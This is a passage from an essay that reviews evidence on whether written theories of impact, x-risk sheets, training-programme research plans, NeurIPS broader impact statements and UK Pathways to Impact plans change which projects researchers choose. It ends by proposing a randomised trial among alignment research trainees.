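Amodei traced many of the choices that Calvin criticised to Anthropic's theory of change, which holds that a company at the frontier can raise safety standards across the industry by example. This theory gives Anthropic a reason to continue even when a safety argument is weak, because a company that falls behind would lose its influence. Anthropic would need a separate rule for how weak the argument can become before that reason no longer applies.

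OpenAI has tied safety cases more directly to decisions, at least on paper. It introduced them in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The first review is early enough to keep a model out of internal use, which the pilot on Opus 4 could not have done. OpenAI has described the procedure, but outsiders can't judge how demanding it is without seeing a completed case or learning of a model that failed its review.

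## Forms that require a statement of impact

People who publish a theory of impact by choice probably think about impact anyway, so their documents are weak evidence of whether writing one changes what people work on. Compulsory forms are a better test because reluctant researchers have to fill them in too. But most of the published data cover what people wrote and how they felt about writing it, not what they planned to do before and did afterwards.

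### X-risk sheets

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) designed a form that researchers can attach to a paper to explain how it affects existential risk, or "x-risk". Researchers write answers to seven of the form's 15 questions and tick boxes for the other eight.

| Part of the sheet | Written answers | Boxes to tick if true |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term impact | How the work should reduce existential risk; which dangers it affects directly; which wider factors it affects; a future scenario in which it could save many lives | The results are fragile; no system could do the task much better than people; the approach relies on human reliability; it costs a lot of capability or money |
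| Balance of safety and capabilities | How the work helps safety more than capabilities; how it could bring dangers closer | It advances an ordinary capabilities task; it helps with general goals such as reasoning or efficiency; the skill goes with general ability in people; the safety gain comes with a capabilities gain |
| Other considerations | Remaining uncertainties | None |

Hendrycks and Mazeika let researchers argue that a project helps indirectly, by making safety features cheaper or by improving safety culture, meaning the attitudes to safety among the people who build a system. They deliberately did not require a chain of steps from the research to a prevented disaster. Accidents in complex systems usually have many interacting causes, so they thought that demanding a direct link would exclude useful work. Their account of accidents is fair, but almost any safety paper could claim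 to improve safety culture. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on AI models, answers the question about indirect effects with "Improved monitoring tools, safety culture".

The questions on capabilities are harder to answer in general terms. Researchers whose method makes models safer by making them more capable have to tick a box saying so, and Hendrycks and Mazeika count this as evidence against the work. A reader can then dispute a particular answer. The sheet has no question about why the researchers chose the project or what else they considered. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest, but don't require, that researchers write down what would change their minds.

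At least eight papers published between June 2022 and March 2024 include a completed sheet. Hendrycks co-wrote half of them: *HarmBench*, *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), *Representation Engineering* (2023) and *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). These eight are little evidence that the form spread far beyond its inventors.

For a while, prize money may have encouraged researchers to explain the impact of their work. According to *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, the organisers of a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, offered $50,000 in prizes to researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk, and another $50,000 for the best papers. Two of the eight papers, *The Expertise Problem* (2022) and *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), came out within about two months of the workshop.

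Some researchers answer candidly. *SuperHF* (2023) introduced a way to train models on human feedback that is much easier to implement than the standard method. In the sheet, the researchers acknowledge that this ease is a risk, because the difficulty of the standard method may have kept it within large AI companies. The sheet evidently did not stop them from publishing, though publishing may well have been right.

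*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) says that it does not recommend ways to make AI systems safe, and that any reduction in existential risk from its experiments would come from detecting unsafe systems. Neither answer shows that filling in the sheet changed a decision. Researchers attach the sheet to a finished paper, so it could affect their choice of project only if they already expected to fill it in when they chose that project, or remembered it when they chose the next one.

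### What training programmes ask for

Forms for training programmes come earlier. MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, makes each participant write a research plan of about two to five pages. MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), the instructions for that summer's participants, estimates that this takes five to eight hours. Participants describe a threat from advanced AI, explain how their project might reduce it, and justify choosing this project in particular. Graders award up to 100 points:

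- 20 points for the threat, including whether other people are neglecting it
- 40 points for the "theory of change", including its key assumptions, the ways the project might fail and any risk that it does harm
- 40 points for specific, realistic and measurable activities

This is one of the more demanding forms in the field, and it explicitly rewards people for stating their assumptions. But participants in winter 2023–24 did not have to submit the plan until halfway through the main ten-week research phase, according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. Their mentors had usually helped to shape the projects, and a few had assigned the topics. A participant who discovered in week five that the project had a weak theory of impact would have had to disappoint a mentor and start again with half the time left.

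MATS also wants the plan to help participants evaluate their projects critically and learn to explain their research persuasively to funders, two aims that can conflict. It modelled the plan on its idea of a perfect application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on existential risk. According to MATS, the application, like the plan, requires people to think about their project's threat model and theory of change. Many participants reused parts of their plans when they applied. Someone who expects to send the same document to a funder has a good reason to leave out the most serious doubts, although the points for stating assumptions partly offset this.

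Ten former participants graded the winter plans and gave a median score of 76 out of 100. Participants also estimated how much they had improved on a ten-point scale. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* gives these averages:

| Skill | Average self-rated improvement, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Breadth of knowledge | 1.93 |
| Depth of technical skills | 1.53 |
| Research taste | 1.35 |
| Constructing a theory of change | 1.25 |

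Participants therefore thought they had improved least at the skill worth 40 of the plan's 100 points. They may already have been good at it, and self-ratings are a weak measure. Neither the grades nor the ratings show whether anyone changed or dropped a project because of the plan.

AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which small teams work part-time for about three months, asks prospective project leads for a theory of impact when they apply. *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual*, which covers the round that started in January 2025, lists it as the first of four criteria. Applicants had to explain how the world would be safer if their project succeeded. They had to submit a proposal by 22 September and a revised version by 20 October. Everyone who applied on time got at least one call with an organiser, and the organisers judged only the revised version. The organisers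 also promised to reject any project they expected to advance capabilities more than safety.

This procedure could change what people work on, because applicants get criticism while they can still act on it and because the organisers can reject a project. The organisers could measure the effect by comparing the first and revised proposals, for example by counting how many applicants changed their research question and how many only improved the explanation.

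The camp's theory of impact depends less on the projects than its application form might suggest. The organisers write in *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* that three months of part-time work is short, so they expect the lessons and contacts to matter more than what the teams produce. A project with a mediocre theory of impact could therefore still be worth running if it taught the team a lot.

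### The 2023 workshop on model internals

The workshop exercise inspired by Nanda's longlist, held at an event for AI researchers in the summer of 2023, was closer to a discussion than a form. The organiser listed 11 ways in which studying a model's internals might reduce risk, and participants picked the "impact stories" that seemed most exciting to them. They then discussed a couple in more depth, including what success would look like and how each might fail.

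A few AI safety researchers had given feedback on the list before the workshop, and each had a different favourite: scientific understanding, editing models, and auditing them. The most popular ideas at the workshop included auditing, removing unwanted knowledge, and general scientific understanding. They also included two more technical ideas, extracting knowledge that a model has but does not report and detecting when a model produces a normal-looking answer for an unusual reason. The organiser had expected more scepticism about these two and wondered if they appealed to academics partly for aesthetic reasons.

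The participants chose to attend this session, so their preferences may not represent those of alignment researchers generally. The exercise also measured what excited people, not what they worked on before or afterwards, so the result would have been the same whether everyone who favoured auditing already worked on it or half of them had just changed their minds. Asking each participant six months later what they were working on would have distinguished the two.

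### Broader impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS required all authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors whose work had no foreseeable application could write that the requirement did not apply. The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but that they might reject papers on ethical grounds. A year later they dropped the separate statement and introduced a checklist.

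Three studies cover the experiment, each from a different angle.

| Study | Sample | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ashurst and colleagues | All 1,898 accepted papers | Length, opt-outs and certain words |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues | 300 randomly selected statements | Types of consequence |
| Abuhamad and Rheault | 50 researchers, 74 percent of whom had submitted a paper | Time, effort and attitudes |

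Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) found in *AI Ethics Statements* that the statements had a mean length of 169 words and a median of 138. The shortest was two words, "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, and some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on analysing its ethical consequences.

About 10 percent of papers effectively opted out. Ashurst and colleagues counted every statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and read the other 361. They found 74 of these ambiguous, so the rate could be anywhere from 7 to 11 percent depending on how one counts them. The rate varied much more by subject. A quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 2 percent of papers on applications and 1 percent of papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

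Authors also wrote more about benefits than harms. The average statement contained 4.6 words similar to "positive" and 3.6 similar to "negative". Words similar to "strength" were about twice as common as words similar to "limitation". Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure because a statement can describe a benefit, such as a use in medicine, without any of these words.

Broader impact statements were often closer to technical summaries than analyses of consequences. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) recorded the themes of 300 statements. The most common theme it counted was efficiency, at 30 percent, followed by bias at 24 percent, robustness and reliability at 21 percent, and privacy at 19 percent. Only about 6 percent of statements discussed effects on jobs. Authors frequently presented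 efficiency as a benefit in itself, without explaining who would gain from it.

Some authors ended with a brief warning that would fit hundreds of other papers, such as that any reinforcement learning method might have military uses. Authors of theoretical papers disagreed about whether their work had consequences. In 27 of the 300 statements, they wrote that theoretical work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. In another 30, they described their work as theoretical but discussed possible or indirect effects. This difference may reflect the authors' willingness to speculate more than the research itself.

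Abuhamad and Rheault (*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, 2020) surveyed researchers about writing broader impact statements. Most of those who had submitted papers spent less than two hours on the statement, and about 84 percent wrote it without help from outside their team. More than three quarters believed nobody took the statements into account, and almost 90 percent thought it was unclear how reviewers would assess them. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others found the exercise useful because it made them think. Respondents volunteered after finding the survey through social media, email lists and similar channels, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

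Abuhamad and Rheault suggested better methods, including the theory of change that Carol Weiss described in 1995. A statement of broader impact is less demanding than a theory of impact, because authors can list possible consequences without explaining the steps that lead to them. Even full compliance with the NeurIPS rule would not show how alignment researchers respond to a more demanding form.

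None of the three studies measured whether anyone changed research topic. The rule gave authors little chance to do so, because it applied to papers due within months, when much of the research was already under way. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) had wanted researchers to assess a project's impact before starting it, and warned that statements written afterwards could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research, much as safety cases can become paper safety.

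Supporters had hoped for slower effects, which one year was too short to test. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) argued that a generation of researchers who grew used to thinking about impact might steer their research towards benefiting society, and cited some evidence that such requirements increase outreach and collaboration between disciplines. Ashurst and colleagues also point out that researchers had little guidance and few incentives to do more than the minimum, so the 2020 results may understate what a better-designed rule could achieve.

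The new checklist included a question about whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society. The organisers explained that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The change removed the invitation to advertise benefits, but any discussion of harms now had to share space with the rest of the paper, despite an extra page. The change also made the effects harder to study, because authors could put their discussion anywhere in the text.

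### Pathways to Impact

British research councils required impact statements for longer, and with much more money at stake. From 2009, grant applicants had to submit a plan called Pathways to Impact. According to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*, they had up to two pages to explain how they would work with people outside academia and bring about change there. In a separate summary of up to 4,000 characters, they described who would benefit and how.

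Unlike the NeurIPS statement, this form came before the funded research, so it could have influenced which projects people proposed and, in principle, which ones reviewers chose. But applicants could also settle on a project first and write the plan last. According to the University of Oxford's *What do the recent changes to Pathways to Impact mean*, people often left the plan until the end and generally thought it had little effect on funding decisions.

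Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer's *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?* (2017) examines how candid the plans were, drawing on interviews with about 50 academics at two research universities, one in Britain and one in Australia, where funders had a similar requirement. Many described exaggerating the likely impact of their research, and some regarded the statements as made up. They tended to see this as a regrettable but necessary part of competing for grants.

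These interviews cannot show what share of applicants exaggerated, because the sample was small and came from only two universities. But they show that grant applicants had a reason to exaggerate, since they believed they might lose money if they admitted that a benefit was unlikely. The NeurIPS statements mostly avoided this problem because authors had little to gain from a good statement, and many wrote a short one quickly. A funder that wants candour therefore has to make it safe to admit doubts, for example by giving credit for a well-described weakness, as MATS does in its grading.

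UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the research councils, dropped the requirement from 1 March 2020, mainly to reduce bureaucracy. Its executive committee had agreed to the change the previous December, according to Research Professional News' *Memo reveals plans to scrap Pathways to Impact and Summary Impact statement*. Science|Business quotes UKRI's explanation that applicants should not have to "precisely forecast" the long-term benefits of projects whose results are often unpredictable. This explanation resembles Richard Ngo's objection to theories of impact for basic research, though UKRI still wanted applicants to think about impact. The University of Cambridge (2020) told its researchers that impact would still be assessed and that they should now discuss it in the main case for their project, with no extra space.

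In *Ending Pathways to Impact statements should signal the start of wider changes*, Fenby-Hulse thought the plans had encouraged researchers to engage with the wider world and helped to change academic culture, but called them a "blunt tool" and doubted that they had produced significant benefits that would not have happened anyway. Fenby-Hulse proposed starting with a specific change in the world and asking what people need to know and do to bring it about, instead of starting with a piece of research and looking for its benefits. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later adopted much the same order for its focused projects.

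It would be hard to judge the requirement's effect by comparing the projects that UKRI funded before and after dropping it in March 2020. The pandemic began in the same month and redirected a great deal of research, and applicants still had to discuss impact elsewhere in the application. Research Professional News' *Consultation follows controversial move to scrap Pathways to Impact requirement* (2022) reports that UKRI was still asking for views on the role of impact in grant proposals two years later.

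### Evidence from preregistration and start-ups

Preregistration requires researchers to record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data, which makes it harder to present a later idea as the original one.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared large trials of heart treatments funded by a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials. In psychology, Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary papers with registered reports, which a journal reviews and provisionally accepts before the researchers collect data. The first hypothesis held up in 96 percent of ordinary papers but only 44 percent of registered reports.

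These differences are large, but neither study was a randomised experiment. Treatments for heart disease also improved over the period, which makes it harder for a new drug to show a benefit. Psychologists may choose registered reports for their riskier hypotheses. Even so, such factors seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 96 and 44 percent.

A written commitment is much weaker if nobody compares it with what happened. Aline Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked 27 preregistered studies in a leading psychology journal against their plans. Only two followed the plan completely, and only one of the others disclosed every departure from it. The plans were still useful because they let Claesen's team find the changes.

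Preregistration supports the case for putting a date on a theory of impact and having someone return to it later. It doesn't show that writing one helps researchers choose better projects, because preregistration mainly affects how they analyse and report a study they have already chosen. A psychologist can also test a prediction within months, whereas an alignment researcher can test only the early steps of a theory of impact that quickly.

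Experiments on start-ups come closer to measuring changes of direction. Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues (2020), in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, randomly divided 116 Italian start-ups into two groups and gave both the same amount of business training. One group also learned to state the theory behind their business idea, turn it into testable hypotheses and decide in advance what results would support it. Over about a year, this group was more likely to switch to a different idea and performed better. A later analysis of four such trials, covering 759 firms, found that founders with this training were also more likely to abandon their ideas. They more often made a few major changes of direction than none or many.

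These trials are the best reason to think that explicit theories can change what people work on. But the founders had months of training and could test their hypotheses on customers, whereas most researchers spend a few hours on a form. The founders also had a clear sign of failure if nobody bought their product. The trials therefore support a programme of writing, testing and deciding much more than a compulsory paragraph.

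### A trial for alignment researchers

A programme such as MATS could test the effect directly. Before the programme starts, each participant would list three projects they might do and rank them. The organisers would then randomly assign half of the participants to write a short theory of impact for each project, including its most important assumptions and the result that would make them drop the project. The other half would spend the same time on technical plans for their three projects, because any careful planning might lead people to change their minds.

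Everyone would then choose a project. Four weeks later, two assessors who did not know which group each person was in would compare the person's current research question with the one they first chose. The main outcome would be the share of people whose question had changed. The second group could write their theories of impact halfway through, as MATS participants did in 2023–24, so nobody would miss the exercise.

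The number of participants needed depends mostly on how large an effect the organisers want to detect. Suppose 20 percent of people would change projects after writing only technical plans. The following sample sizes would then give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

| Share who change after writing theories of impact | Participants needed in total | Cohorts of 56 people |
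|---|---|---|
| 30% | 588 | 11 |
| 35% | 276 | 5 |
| 45% | 108 | 2 |

Mentors evaluated 56 participants in the winter 2023–24 round of MATS, so a trial in a single round could detect only a very large effect. Several programmes could pool their results, or one programme could run the trial for a few years. A trial of 276 people is probably the best compromise. If it found no difference, the organisers could be fairly confident that the exercise does not have a large effect on the choice of project, though it could still have a small one.

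The trial should include only people who can choose their own topic, since a participant whose mentor assigns it cannot change topic in response to the exercise. The organisers should also randomise within each mentor's group, so that one persuasive mentor cannot skew the result. Participants who share an office will discuss their projects, which would probably make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect.

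To test whether people who changed projects chose better ones, experienced researchers could compare each abandoned first choice with its replacement without knowing which was which. They should see only plain descriptions, because a well-written theory of impact might sway them for the same reason it swayed its author. In a trial of 276 people, if 35 percent of those who wrote theories of impact switched, there would be about 48 pairs to judge. That would be enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement if the judges really preferred the new project 70 percent of the time.

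The judges could still be wrong about which research will make AI safer. A year later, the organisers could check something more concrete, such as whether an AI company, a government institute or another research team had used the results. Most student projects in both groups would probably go unused, so the organisers would need a much larger trial to find a difference.

Programmes that do not want to randomise could start more simply by asking each participant what they intend to work on and what would make them stop. They could ask on the first day, then again just before and just after the participant writes the research plan. The programme would then know how many people changed direction and what reasons they gave at the time, although a change between the last two dates would not prove that the plan caused it.
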